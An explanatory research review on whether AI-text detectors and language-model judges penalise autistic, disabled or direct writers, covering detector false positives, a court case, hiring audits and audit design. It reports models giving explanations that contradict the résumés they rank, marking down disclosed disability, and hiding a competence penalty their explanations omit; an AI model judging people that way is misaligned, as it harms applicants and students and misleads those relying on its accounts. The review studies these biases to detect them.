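Readers can doubt that a writer produced the text, knows the subject or is telling the truth. The most direct evidence is about authorship. An AI-text detector from 2019 flagged posts from autism forums slightly more often than posts from other forums, but nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with a current detector. Two studies of competence found that language models tended to pass over job applicants who revealed a disability. A third study tested writing style instead and found that models preferred confident answers to hedged ones, which could sometimes help a direct writer.

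### Who wrote the text?

Autistic people were reporting false accusations of using AI before anyone had measured the problem. Chambers and Kelley cite a professor who was accused of using AI to write emails and thought being autistic was the reason. A student in the same position blamed her "formulaic" style. Two neurodivergent researchers ran their own writing through several AI detectors and got far more false positives than the makers advertised. These stories can't show that autistic people are at greater risk, because other people report false accusations too. In a 2023 survey, 10 per cent of American teenagers said they had been falsely accused of using AI for an assignment.

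Chambers and Kelley collected posts from 13 Reddit forums for autistic people and, for comparison, 12 popular forums with similar long, first-person posts. They kept one post per user and dropped anything under 1,000 characters. They also tried to remove posts by relatives of autistic people from the first group, and posts by likely autistic people from the second. This left 59,947 posts, which they ran through OpenAI's 2019 detector.

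The detector flagged 1.9 per cent of the posts from autism forums as machine-written and 1.5 per cent of the others. After Chambers and Kelley adjusted for length, date, perplexity and other features of the text, the odds of a flag were 1.25 times as high for the autism-forum posts, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 1.09 to 1.42. The odds are $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of a flag. Because flags were rare, the risk was also about a quarter higher.

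Posts from the autism forums were shorter on average, and the detector flagged short posts more often. Chambers and Kelley therefore ran a second experiment, cutting every post to 300 words and discarding shorter ones, which left 33,216 posts. The detector flagged 1.7 per cent of the autism-forum posts and 1.2 per cent of the others, an odds ratio of 1.50 (about 1.24 to 1.81). This interval overlaps the one from the first experiment, so the gap may not really have grown, but a difference in length doesn't explain it.

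In 10,000 full-length posts from each group, the detector would flag 190 from the autism forums and 150 from the others. If the posts were equal in length, it would flag 170 and 120. Most of the flags on autism-forum posts would therefore remain even if the detector flagged both groups at the lower rate. A school worried about false accusations would protect more autistic students by finding a detector with fewer false positives than by closing the gap between groups in this one.

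### What could explain the gap?

Some of the flags may have been correct, because the posts date from 2010 to 2024 and a few of the later ones could be machine-written. If members of the autism forums used chatbots more than other posters did, the detector might have flagged their posts more often without making more mistakes. Posts from before 2020 would give a better test, because hardly anyone had access to a capable text generator then. Chambers and Kelley adjusted for whether a post came before or after 2020, but they did not report the gap for the older posts alone.

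Group membership is also uncertain, because anyone can post in an autism forum and many autistic people post elsewhere without mentioning their diagnosis. Chambers and Kelley suspect that this mixing makes the gap look smaller than it is. But the forums also differed in subject, which could account for some of the gap. *Mirroring Minds* found with ADHD that people's vocabulary can change a lot when they move from one forum to another.

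Chambers and Kelley made the problem of subject matter worse by removing general posts that contained keywords about autism, which they did to keep autistic writers out of the comparison group. Words like "autistic" and "diagnosis" therefore appeared mainly in the autistic group's posts. If such words raise the detector's score, part of the gap comes from what people wrote about, which is closer to identity-term bias than to a style penalty. Masking those words and running the detector again would help separate the two.

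The autism-forum posts had slightly higher perplexity, so the usual explanation for false positives, that some people write predictably, doesn't work here. In the first experiment, higher perplexity made a flag less likely, which should have slightly favored these writers. In the second, it made no clear difference. Chambers and Kelley point out that clinicians describe autistic language as both clichéd and full of unusual phrases. Clichés would lower perplexity, while unusual phrases would raise it. None of the features they measured captured what the detector was reacting to.

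The biggest reason for caution is the detector, which was built to recognise text from GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019. Detectors of this type perform very differently from one test to another. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested one on human writing from before 2020 and found that it wrongly flagged 31 to 78 per cent of passages as AI-generated, depending on the genre. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, report a false-positive rate of 93 per cent for academic manuscripts by people writing in a second language.

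Jabarian and Imas found a rate of 65 per cent for blogs, so informal writing doesn't explain why the Reddit figures were below 2 per cent. The teams may have used different detector versions or settings. A gap of 0.4 percentage points on Reddit doesn't reliably predict the gap on student essays, even for the same kind of detector.

The old detector may still be in use. Chambers and Kelley briefly tried a free detection website, and its scores matched those from OpenAI's model to two decimal places. The site was probably running that model under another name, so a teacher who pastes an essay into a free tool could be relying on 2019 technology without knowing it.

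### Detectors in use in 2026

The best current detectors make far fewer mistakes overall. The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial products on 495 passages that well-known authors had written before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, while Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, used a much larger collection of 9,687 English documents by human writers. A newer version of Pangram flagged none, and Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose language model, flagged one. (One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker.)

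At a rate of one in 10,000, even writers with twice the average risk would rarely be falsely accused. But the rate in a small group can be much higher than the average, and neither test recorded whether the writers were neurodivergent. Suppose 3 per cent of the 9,687 documents, or about 290, were by autistic people. If Pangram wrongly flagged 1 per cent of autistic people's writing, it would have flagged none of those 290 about one time in 20. The result is therefore barely compatible with a rate for autistic writers of 1 per cent, 100 times as high as one in 10,000, though nothing suggests that the rate is that high.

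Detector companies have published little evidence on this question. Pangram reports a false positive rate of 0.032 per cent for people writing in English as a second language, but there seems to be no equivalent figure for neurodivergent writers. Turnitin, which many universities use, told Times Higher Education that it tests to keep false positives below 1 per cent (*‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’*). According to a 2024 Bloomberg article in the AI Incident Database, Turnitin does not train specifically on neurodivergent students' writing and has no medical histories to help identify it.

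AI detectors also differ greatly in accuracy. When the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, tested detectors on human writing, some correctly identified every text as human and others got every one wrong, The Decoder reports in *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing*.

How an institution reads a detector's results also matters. GPTZero and Pangram can return a verdict of "mixed" when a text seems partly machine-written. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports a test of both detectors on essays submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both rarely labelled these essays "AI", but GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers counted "mixed" verdicts as AI use and also accepted less confident verdicts. A university that treats every "mixed" verdict as grounds for an accusation would wrongly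 accuse many more writers than the headline false positive rates suggest.

A dyslexic student who came up with all the ideas for an essay might also be flagged for using software to correct the spelling and grammar. In most of their tests, Desai and colleagues counted any human text that had passed through a language model as AI prose, even when the model had changed only about 2 per cent of the words. Pangram applies a threshold and ignores very light editing. A flag on the student's essay could therefore be correct by Desai and colleagues' definition and wrong by Pangram's, and neither definition establishes whether the student cheated.

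Some models can judge who supplied a document's ideas separately from who wrote its prose. Desai and colleagues asked models to make both judgements on a sample of 860 documents, some of which had human ideas but prose that a model had written or polished. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly attributed the ideas to a person in 99 per cent of these, and the prose to AI in 81 per cent. A teacher who received both judgements would have less reason to treat a student who used a grammar tool like one who submitted a chatbot's essay.

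### A student's case in court

An AI detector's score can lead to a finding of misconduct, as happened at Adelphi University in New York. In 2024, Orion Newby, a first-year student there, submitted a history essay he had worked on with a tutor. Turnitin rated it 100 per cent AI-generated, his professor gave it zero, and the university found he had broken its rules. Two other detectors had labelled the essay human-written.

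LCW, a law firm, says in *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record For Student* (2026) that Newby was in a support programme for students with autism and related disorders. His mother told Newsday that he has ADHD and disorders of language and auditory processing. Neither account says he is autistic.

In January 2026, a judge ordered the university to clear Newby's record and called its finding "without valid basis and devoid of reason". The university official who made the finding had not considered the other two detectors' results, and had also ruled on Newby's appeal. The judge did not decide whether Turnitin is biased against neurodivergent students, and one case can't show that it is.

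The professor relied on his own judgment as well as software, writing that the essay lacked the voice he associated with Newby "or any college student". Chambers and Kelley describe a university admissions officer whose own criteria for spotting AI-written essays closely resembled clinical descriptions of autistic storytelling. If people already suspect formal or unusual prose, a more accurate detector could protect autistic students by contradicting those suspicions, provided that the people in charge believe the result.

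People accused of using AI may also start to write differently. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes a ghostwriter who lost confidence in her style after a client's detectors flagged her work. She now avoids dashes and sometimes leaves out commas to make her writing look more human. For an autistic writer, suppressing a natural style would be another form of masking.

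### Is the writer competent?

The best-known hiring audit tested the effect of disclosing a disability. In *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*, Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) started with the résumé of a disabled graduate student in computer science. They made a second version that added a leadership award, a scholarship, a place on a discussion panel and membership of a student organisation, each of which named a disability. They asked GPT-4, a leading model at the time, to rank the two versions for a research job at a software company.

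The longer résumé contained everything in the shorter one plus extra achievements, so an unbiased judge should have preferred it. When the additions mentioned autism, GPT-4 never ranked it first in ten trials. Choosing at random would produce ten losses in a row about once in 1,000 attempts. In 60 trials covering autism, depression, blindness, deafness, cerebral palsy and disability in general, GPT-4 ranked the longer résumé first only 15 times. Length was not the problem, because GPT-4 did not penalise extra awards unrelated to disability.

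Some of GPT-4's explanations contradicted the résumés. It wrote that the autism résumé put less emphasis on leadership, although that résumé listed an extra leadership award. It also tended to treat disability-related achievements as diversity work that might distract from research. A customised GPT-4 with instructions to avoid prejudice against disabled people ranked the autism résumé first in three of ten trials. With so few trials, that improvement could easily be due to chance.

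The audit used one person's résumé, one job and a model that is now several generations old. It convincingly shows that GPT-4 could mark down a better-qualified applicant in those conditions, but it doesn't measure what employers' software does today.

Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, tested how answers on the disability form that many employers use alongside the résumé affect language models' hiring choices. They asked five small models, including GPT-4o mini, to choose one of three candidates with the same name, gender, race and qualifications. One candidate declared a disability, one declared none and one preferred not to answer. They ran about 102,000 trials covering 16 occupations.

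All five models chose the candidate without a disability most often. GPT-4o mini selected candidates who declined to say whether they had a disability even less often than those who declared one. In one explanation, the model Mistral wrote that a man who had declared no disability might be "more confident and self-assured", although the form gave no evidence of his confidence.

The design probably makes the preference look stronger than it would be in real hiring. The candidates were otherwise identical and the models had to choose one, so even a tiny preference could decide every result. With real applicants, differences in experience might outweigh it. The prompt also defined disability with a long list of conditions, from cancer to migraine, that grouped autism, ADHD and dyslexia under "neurodivergence". The results therefore can't show how the models would treat an applicant who disclosed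 autism specifically.

Both studies tested disclosure, not writing style. Glazko and colleagues kept the rest of the résumé the same, and Kamruzzaman and Kim's candidates wrote nothing beyond their answers on the form.

### When directness might help

*I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues, 2025) tested how hedged wording affects the way language models judge job interview answers. The researchers prepared a confident answer and a hedged one, with phrases such as "I think", "perhaps" and "it seems", for each of 100 questions, mostly for software roles. They used GPT-4o to vary the wording and checked by hand that the content stayed the same. Seven models then scored the answers out of five and decided whether the candidate should advance.

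Confident answers averaged 3.28 and hedged ones 2.61, about 20 per cent lower. The reported figure of 25.6 per cent appears to be the gap as a share of the lower score. Every model rated the confident answers higher, and candidates who hedged more often failed to advance or advanced only with reservations.

The models also judged candidates' skill. In a sample of 11 confident and 11 hedging interviews, Llama 70B credited 7 of the confident candidates with at least a basic technical understanding, but only 2 of the hedging ones. It praised the clarity of 8 confident candidates and no hedging ones.

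This comes much closer to showing a style penalty than either disclosure study does, but the answers being compared may not have had quite the same content. "I think the server ran out of memory" can express real doubt, and an employer might reasonably want to know how sure a candidate is. Kharchenko and colleagues tried to use hedges that wouldn't suggest ignorance, but a reader can't reliably tell a polite hedge from an uncertain one. All the models were smaller than the leading ones of the time, and the study did not include autistic candidates or test bluntness.

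If the finding holds more widely, whether language models penalise directness may depend on what they are asked to judge. A colleague might write "Sections one to four are done" or "I think sections one to four should be more or less done". The hedged version sounds softer but less competent, so a judge that scores competence might prefer the first, while a judge that scores warmth might prefer the second. GPT-4o's criticism of blunt replies is therefore compatible with these models' preference for confident answers, because the researchers asked for different judgements.

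Autistic applicants would not necessarily gain overall, because directness is not the same as confidence, and some autistic people qualify their statements very carefully. A candidate as cautious as the autistic adults who chose "don't know" in the earlier version of Wilson and Bishop's test might write, "This works in version 3. I have not tested it in version 4." The second sentence is useful and honest, but a model that treats every expression of doubt as weakness could mark it down. Two autistic applicants might therefore get opposite results from the same software, and an average for the whole group would hide both results.

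### Is the writer telling the truth?

Results about authorship or competence can't show whether a language model would believe an autistic person's statement. In the envelope experiment, people wrongly judged honest autistic speakers to be more deceptive, but they were watching video rather than reading text.

A model that reads a written statement could still react to the wording. Suppose an investigator asks, "Were you in the office on Tuesday?" and an employee replies, "I was in the building from 08:52. I did not enter room 4." The employee may be giving an exact answer, but a suspicious reader might wonder why they mentioned room 4 or think they had avoided the question. GPT-4o drew a similar inference when it described some literal replies as "purposeful deflection". However, the models that Wu and Shi tested judged a whistleblower's motives more generously than people did, so a model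 won't necessarily be suspicious.

A fair test would need both true and false statements from autistic and non-autistic people. If every statement were true, a model that labelled everything true would get a perfect score. Researchers would also need to know which statements were true without relying on the speakers, as they did in the envelope experiment.

When a detector flags a student's essay and the student denies using AI, the teacher has to decide whether to believe the student or the software. Suppose one essay in ten is machine-written and the detector catches 90 per cent of those. With the false positive rates that Chambers and Kelley found for full-length posts, about 16 of every 100 flagged essays by autistic students would be the students' own work, compared with 13 of every 100 by other students. With a false positive rate of one in 10,000, only about one flagged essay in 1,000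 would be the student's own work. But if the rate for autistic students were 1 per cent, which current tests can't quite rule out, about one in 11 of their flagged essays would be their own work.

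## Why would a model penalise a direct or literal style?

Nobody has traced a penalty for directness to its cause inside a particular model. It could come from the text a model learns from, the labels people put on training examples, the human choices used to teach a chatbot how to answer, or the instructions the model gets when it judges. The evidence is strongest for the instructions, because adding two sentences about autism and neurodiversity made GPT-4o far more lenient towards the same literal replies. For the other three, researchers have demonstrated part of the process, but the link to autistic people's writing is inferred or conjectured.

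### Associations in training text

A language model learns which words and ideas tend to appear together in its training text. Much of what people have written about autism is clinical, so a model may connect the word "autism" with illness and deficits. Brandsen and colleagues found such associations in older encoders. We can infer fairly safely that these came from the training text, because those encoders had little else to learn from.

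Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel (2026), in *When Machines Get It Wrong*, looked for similar associations in chatbots. They gave 28 statements about autism to 178 people in Spain and to the May 2025 versions of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini. Eighteen statements were myths, such as "Autistic people have no empathy", and ten were facts. The reported error rate was 36.2 per cent for people and 44.8 per cent for the models. The models did well on medical myths that scientists have publicly rejected, such as the claim that screens cause autism, but worse on statements about autistic people's emotions and social lives. The researchers suggest that the models learned about autism only from text, which often describes deficits, whereas a fifth of the participants were close to an autistic person. They did not examine any training text, so this explanation is also an inference.

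The comparison is hard to trust. The researchers counted a person as agreeing with a statement if they chose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, but recorded the models' answers as percentages of agreement. Their figures for each statement also imply that people were wrong about 24 per cent of the time, not 36.2. The headline numbers may be average agreement with all 28 statements, true and false. Someone who answered everything correctly would agree with 10 of them, or 36 per cent, so if that explanation is right, the models' higher figure would not necessarily mean that they made more mistakes.

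Even a reliable result would concern claims about autistic people, not their writing. These associations would lead a model to penalise the style of a text that never mentions autism only if the model inferred from the style that the writer was autistic and then marked them down for it. No study seems to have shown this. Another possible explanation is that blunt sentences often appear in online arguments, so a model connects the wording itself with hostility. It would then penalise anyone who wrote that way, autistic or not. This is also conjecture, but it requires fewer steps.

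### How a majority vote becomes a label

A classifier can also learn to penalise a direct style from its training labels. Suppose a company training a hostility classifier asks five annotators to read "You did not say which version you need." Four call it hostile and one calls it neutral. The company uses the majority verdict, so it labels the message hostile and discards the neutral vote. If another 99 messages of this kind split the annotators in the same way, the training data will contain 100 such messages labelled hostile and none labelled neutral, and training will push the classifier's score for similar messages towards 1. If the company had used the share of hostile votes as the label instead, training would have pushed the score towards 0.8, which reflects the one vote in five for neutral.

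In practice, different people may read each message. If a share $q$ of all readers would call messages like this hostile, the chance that at least three of five annotators do so is

$$M(q)=\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}q^k(1-q)^{5-k}$$

When $q$ is 0.8, 94 per cent of the labels will be "hostile". When $q$ is 0.6, 68 per cent will be, and when $q$ is 0.2, only 6 per cent will be. Majority voting therefore exaggerates whatever most readers think. It increases the penalty for bluntness if most readers dislike bluntness, and reduces it if most readers don't mind.

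Majority voting also makes small changes to a panel ineffective. If the company replaced one of the four annotators who objected with someone who read the message as neutral, the vote would be three to two and the label would stay the same.

This follows from arithmetic, but whether it has happened to autistic people's writing is conjecture, because no study seems to have asked annotators of known neurotypes to label the same blunt messages for hostility. The nearest evidence concerns labels for prejudice. In *Algorithmic Fragility*, Rizvi and colleagues cite their companion study, which found that majority voting under-represents the judgements of people close to the autistic community. They therefore used labels that gave more weight to annotators who were autistic or had accepting attitudes. Those annotators were judging whether a sentence was prejudiced against autistic people, which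 draws on knowledge of the community that judging hostility may not require.

Majority votes are useful because individual labels are unreliable. According to *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), annotators in a pilot study who labelled anti-autistic sentences twice agreed with themselves about as often as expected by chance (an average score of −0.06). The score for the final dataset was higher but still low, at 0.21. A lone dissenting vote could therefore be a mistake as easily as a different way of reading. Developers who discard dissenting votes lose both, and can't tell them apart unless they ask the same people again.

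### What people reward in chatbots

Preference data could teach a chatbot to favour elaboration and warmth, and there is strong evidence that people like elaboration. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed the ratings that 1,396 people gave to 29,347 chatbot answers in late 2023. When answers to the same question were compared, an answer one standard deviation longer scored about 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale, after adjusting for other features of the text and for which model wrote it. Lists and headings raised ratings by 1.9 points, while refusals and disclaimers lowered ratings by 2.1. In written feedback, 24 per cent of participants asked at least once for a longer or more detailed answer, and only 7 per cent asked for a shorter one.

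The evidence on warmth is weaker. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that the answers people chose were slightly more positive and supportive than those they rejected, but that sentiment and politeness each had limited influence.

A slight preference can still turn into a strong habit. The scoring model built from preference data often gives each answer a number $r$, so that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

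$$P(\text{A over B})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose 55 per cent of people prefer the warmer of two otherwise identical answers. An accurate scoring model will score the warmer answer higher by $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.2. If training rewards the chatbot only for a high score, it will learn to give the warmer answer almost every time, even though 45 per cent of people prefer the plainer one. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites research that found the same effect with answer length, where training greatly amplified a slight skew in the preference data.

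Scoring models can also depart from people's preferences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports a test that isolated several superficial features of answers, in which the models' preferences conflicted with those of most people in 39.4 per cent of the comparisons. The researchers also found that such features were unevenly spread between the chosen and rejected answers in the data behind widely used scoring models, so a model could learn to use them as a shortcut.

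None of this shows that preference data makes a model mark down blunt people. The raters were judging chatbots, and somebody who wants a friendly assistant may not expect friendliness from a colleague reporting on sections one to four. Learning to write warmly also doesn't necessarily make a chatbot favour warmth when it grades other people's writing, although if a developer used the scoring model itself as a judge, its preferences would affect the grades. A preference for elaboration could even help some autistic writers, since the emails that Livingston and colleagues described lacked pleasantries but not detail.

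*Algorithmic Fragility*, by Rizvi and colleagues, makes the boldest claim about this stage, that training on majority preferences teaches models a sanitised, neurotypical idea of acceptable language. Part of the evidence is the experiment in which models rewrote AUTALIC sentences as an autistic or a neurotypical person. For the seven models kept in this analysis, a sentiment classifier scored each sentence before and after rewriting, from −1 (confidently negative) to 1 (confidently positive). Both versions were about 0.30 more positive than the originals. The autistic version rose only 0.01 more than the neurotypical version, a difference the researchers call negligible.

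If the models did soften the sentences, they did so whichever kind of person they were imitating. That would fit a general tendency to use positive language better than a stereotype of autistic people. But the failed rewrites distort this measure too. A sentiment classifier would probably score a bare heading such as "Rewritten Sentence:" as neutral, so an angry post would appear to become more positive even though the model hadn't softened it. The 0.30 is therefore an uncertain measure of how much the models changed the tone.

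The cause is uncertain too, because Rizvi and colleagues did not compare the same model before and after preference training. They inferred the role of that training from how different kinds of failure clustered in different model families. All seven models were small and open, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and they were generating text, not judging it. A model that softens a sentence when asked to rewrite it might still give the original a good score.

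### The wording of the prompt

Of the suspected causes, researchers have varied only the judging prompt while keeping the model and the direct replies the same. But a prompt's effect depends on what the model has already learned. The basic prompt never told GPT-4o to penalise bluntness, so that reaction must have come from its earlier training.

*Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared a prompt containing detailed marking criteria with one that said little more than "Please score this answer from 1 to 10". The detailed prompt made a GPT-4o judge stricter. On one set of questions, its average mark for the same answers fell from 7.04 to 6.60. The marks given by JudgeLM, a model built for grading, changed much less.

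Gao and colleagues conclude that the prompt changes how strict a judge is but not how much it penalises answers with superficial faults such as padding or irrelevant references. Their scores don't support this very well. They compared answers from a small model trained on clean examples with answers from the same model trained on faulty ones. Under the minimal prompt, the clean-trained model was about 0.4 points ahead on all three sets of questions. Under the detailed prompt, its lead was 0.24 on one set, 0.81 on another and 1.17 on the third. The prompt may therefore have changed which qualities the judge rewarded, as well as how strict it was.

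The tone of a prompt may affect a model's judgements, as well as the criteria it contains. *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?* (2026) tested 15 prompt wordings at five levels of politeness on a model that judged whether search results were relevant. It describes the effect of tone as a shift in the judge's severity. A uniform shift would not be a style penalty, since it would affect everyone equally. It could still hurt blunt writers if a style penalty from another source had already left many of them just above a pass mark.

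Telling a language model judge to ignore a feature doesn't reliably work. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) instructed five 2026 models to disregard length when comparing two answers. All five still changed some verdicts when the better answer contained padding. The instruction did not cover tone.

### Formatting, length and emotion

Whatever the cause, language models react to form when they judge. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models pairs of answers with the same content and let them choose either answer or declare a tie. In some pairs, one answer was plain prose and the other used markdown, a code for headings, bullet points and bold type. In others, one answer was nearly three times as long as the other. The table shows how often each model chose the formatted or longer answer, minus how often it chose the other.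 A score of 0 means no overall preference, and 1 means the model always chose the formatted or longer answer.

| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 |

Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so some preference for it might be reasonable. To check, Soumik asked two people to judge 30 of the pairs. They chose the markdown version 57 per cent of the time on average, while every model except GPT-4o chose it between 73 and 97 per cent of the time. The check was small, but it suggests that most of these models favour formatting more than people do.

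The paper uses "style bias" to mean a preference about formatting, which is unrelated to bluntness. GPT-4o barely reacted to formatting in these pairs but objected to most of the blunt replies that Haroon and colleagues gave it, so a model's sensitivity to formatting does not predict its sensitivity to bluntness. The results for length are more relevant to terse writers, who would be at a disadvantage with Llama and the two Gemini models but not with Claude or GPT-4o. All five models preferred the longer answer when the shorter one had been cut off and lacked content, so they could distinguish completeness from padding at least some of the time.

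An experiment by Lukassen and colleagues suggests that newer models now penalise padding. They are also much less likely than older models to favour an answer because it comes first or second. But emotional tone swayed the 2026 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, no less than it swayed the 2024 models. The researchers used answers that an earlier team had rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful without changing the conclusion. They also tested eight typed decision models, a cheaper kind of judge that gives a probability for each permitted verdict without writing an explanation. A typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99 to 42 per cent when the better of two answers had an emotional tone.

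This counts against the idea that judges reward warmth. The emotional answers lost to calmer but worse ones, so a flat, factual style might be an advantage in such a comparison. Gao and colleagues, who define tone bias as favouring agreeable wording over blunt wording of the same facts, also found that answers rewritten to exploit judges' biases generally scored lower than the originals. But the rewritten answers in both studies could have been worse in other ways. One angry answer included the line "Do I have to spell it out for you?", which most people would find rude. The questions were also mostly factual or technical, where a reader wants a correct answer more than a kind one, so a judge that marks down an excitable explanation of arithmetic could still mark down a curt email.

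### Dialects and second languages

Research on other groups shows more directly that a model can penalise the way a person writes without being told who they are. The best-known work concerns African American English. In 2019, Sap and colleagues reported that hate speech classifiers flagged tweets in this dialect as offensive more often than other tweets. In 2024, Hofmann and colleagues adapted the matched-guise technique, in which people judge a speaker from versions of a message in different dialects, and found that language models judged people more negatively when their text was in African American English. This work is now mainly of historical interest because the models tested are several generations old.

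In *Invisible Filters*, Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 1.5 rate transcripts of practice job interviews by 99 people in India and 95 in the UK and Ireland. The researchers removed names, places and other identifying details, but both models rated the Indian candidates less employable. The British and Irish candidates still scored 0.44 points higher on a five-point scale after the researchers adjusted for sentence length, vocabulary, readability and hedging. When GPT-4o separately rated copies of 50 Indian transcripts with names that suggested different genders, regions and castes, the names had no robust effect.

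The two groups were saying different things, so the ratings don't establish that the models penalised Indian English. All the Indian candidates were students aged 18 to 23, whereas about half of the others were 30 or older and probably had more work experience to describe. Software produced the transcripts and may have made more mistakes with Indian accents. No people rated the interviews, so the models' scores can't be compared with human ones. On directness, neither hedging nor assertive words such as "clearly" made a significant difference to the ratings.

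In *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese*, Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara (2026) kept the content much more constant by pairing each email from a learner of Japanese with a version that a native speaker had rewritten to say the same thing. In the emails, the learners asked for a recommendation letter, asked for more time or declined a request. Japanese people and six language models rated the writer from 1 to 5 on fluency, status (whether they seemed intelligent, competent and educated) and solidarity (whether they seemed approachable, trustworthy and considerate). The people and the models were given no information about the writers.

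People rated the learners lower, by 1.11 points for fluency, 0.57 for status and 0.49 for solidarity. All six models also rated them lower on all three measures. GPT-5.4, the newest, marked them down by 0.95 for fluency and 0.62 for status, a slightly larger status penalty than the human one. The models' penalties for solidarity were smaller than the human one, at most 0.38. Although the models clearly rated learners lower for status, their written explanations rarely mentioned competence, so an employer who read only the explanations would have missed that penalty.

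This is the clearest evidence that form alone can lower a language model's rating of a writer. It is imperfect because a native speaker who rewrites a request may also make it more polite. Still, it shows that a model can penalise style when the writer's group isn't mentioned, and the ratings cover competence and trustworthiness, two of the judgements that matter to autistic people.

The analogy is a much weaker guide to whether models penalise directness. Orita and colleagues attribute the gaps partly to reading effort, because people think less of a writer whose text is hard to process, and grammatical mistakes make it harder. A direct message may be easier to process than a tactful one. In the small study by Shevchuk-Hill and colleagues, autistic students' stories also had fewer grammatical errors than other students' stories. Bluntness would more plausibly affect solidarity, because a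 blunt writer can be perfectly clear but seem inconsiderate, and these models were more lenient than people on solidarity. Dialects and learners' errors are also fairly distinctive, whereas people of every neurotype write blunt messages, so bluntness gives a model less evidence that a writer belongs to a particular group.

Models can even treat direct requests better than indirect ones. For *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) had GPT-4 write two versions of 427 real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters. One version was direct, and the other added hedges, questions such as "isn't it?", words like "lovely" and phrases such as "let's". Four models tended to answer the direct requests in more formal and sophisticated language, while adding a man's or woman's name made no such difference. The experiment measured how models reply to people rather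 than how they rate them, and a more formal letter is not always a better one. But a model that had learned to penalise direct writing in general would be unlikely to respond this way.

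## How can an evaluation team find out whether its judge is skewed?

High overall accuracy is poor evidence that a judge treats people equally. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four language models on hate speech. For each model, the average of its accuracy on hateful sentences and its accuracy on harmless ones was above 95 per cent. Yet one model, Hy4 Preview, missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than otherwise identical statements about other groups. This bias concerns the group mentioned, but a high accuracy figure could just as easily hide a penalty for a writer's style.

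Suppose a company plans to have a language model score messages between employees for hostility, and to send every message that scores above 0.8 to a manager. The company first asks an evaluation team to check whether the model will rate autistic employees' messages as hostile when they are only blunt.

### Decide what counts as an error

The team should first write down which judgement the model is making, the score at which somebody will act on it, and the reference standard. If the team decides these after seeing the results, it can pick the version that looks best.

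The choice of threshold can change which group a judge appears to favor. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, had GPT-3.5 rate 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in Texas on a scale from 1 to 5. Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than white applicants when only a 5 counted as a pass, but less often when a 4 also counted. The estimates were imprecise, but a team could have reported either result. The company's team should test at 0.8, the threshold at which messages reach a manager.

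For each message, the team needs the writer's account of what they meant, collected before the writer sees any score. It also needs hostility ratings from autistic and non-autistic readers who don't know the writer's neurotype or the model's verdict. A couple of autistic readers won't be enough. When Rizvi and colleagues asked two autistic adults whether 100 sentences were prejudiced against autistic people, the two disagreed about 52 of them. Judging hostility may be easier, but the team should still recruit a larger panel and keep every individual rating.

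Some auditors set a minimum level of agreement between judges. *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (2026) treats any measure as exploratory if its two LLM judges score below 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic for agreement between raters. A minimum is sensible when a question has one right answer, but low agreement about hostility may mean that readers interpret the message differently. Discarding those messages would remove the ones the audit is meant to examine.

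The team should score the model separately against the writers' intent, the autistic panel's ratings and the non-autistic panel's ratings. The company needs to know if the model looks fair only by the non-autistic panel's ratings.

### Matched pairs

One way to test for a style penalty is to write each message in two versions that have the same content but differ in manner, and compare the scores. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) expresses the requirement as

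$$\mathbb{E}[s(T(x))]=\mathbb{E}[s(x)]$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $T(x)$ is a rewrite of it that preserves its facts and logic, $s$ is the judge's score and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average.

Emphasis is the easiest feature to test, because a short program can turn "The file is not in the folder" into "The file is NOT in the folder". Directness takes more care. Deleting "Hi Sam, hope you're well!" from the start of a message leaves the facts alone, but changing "Which version do you need?" to "You did not say which version you need" alters the content slightly by mentioning an omission. The team should therefore change one thing at a time.

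Literalness is the hardest trait to test. The team can compare "I'm drowning in work" with "I have more work than I can finish", because they mean roughly the same thing. It can't make a matched pair from a reply that takes an idiom literally, because someone who misunderstands a remark answers a different question, so the two replies would differ in meaning. For those replies, the best available test is probably to have people judge them too and compare the results with the judge's.

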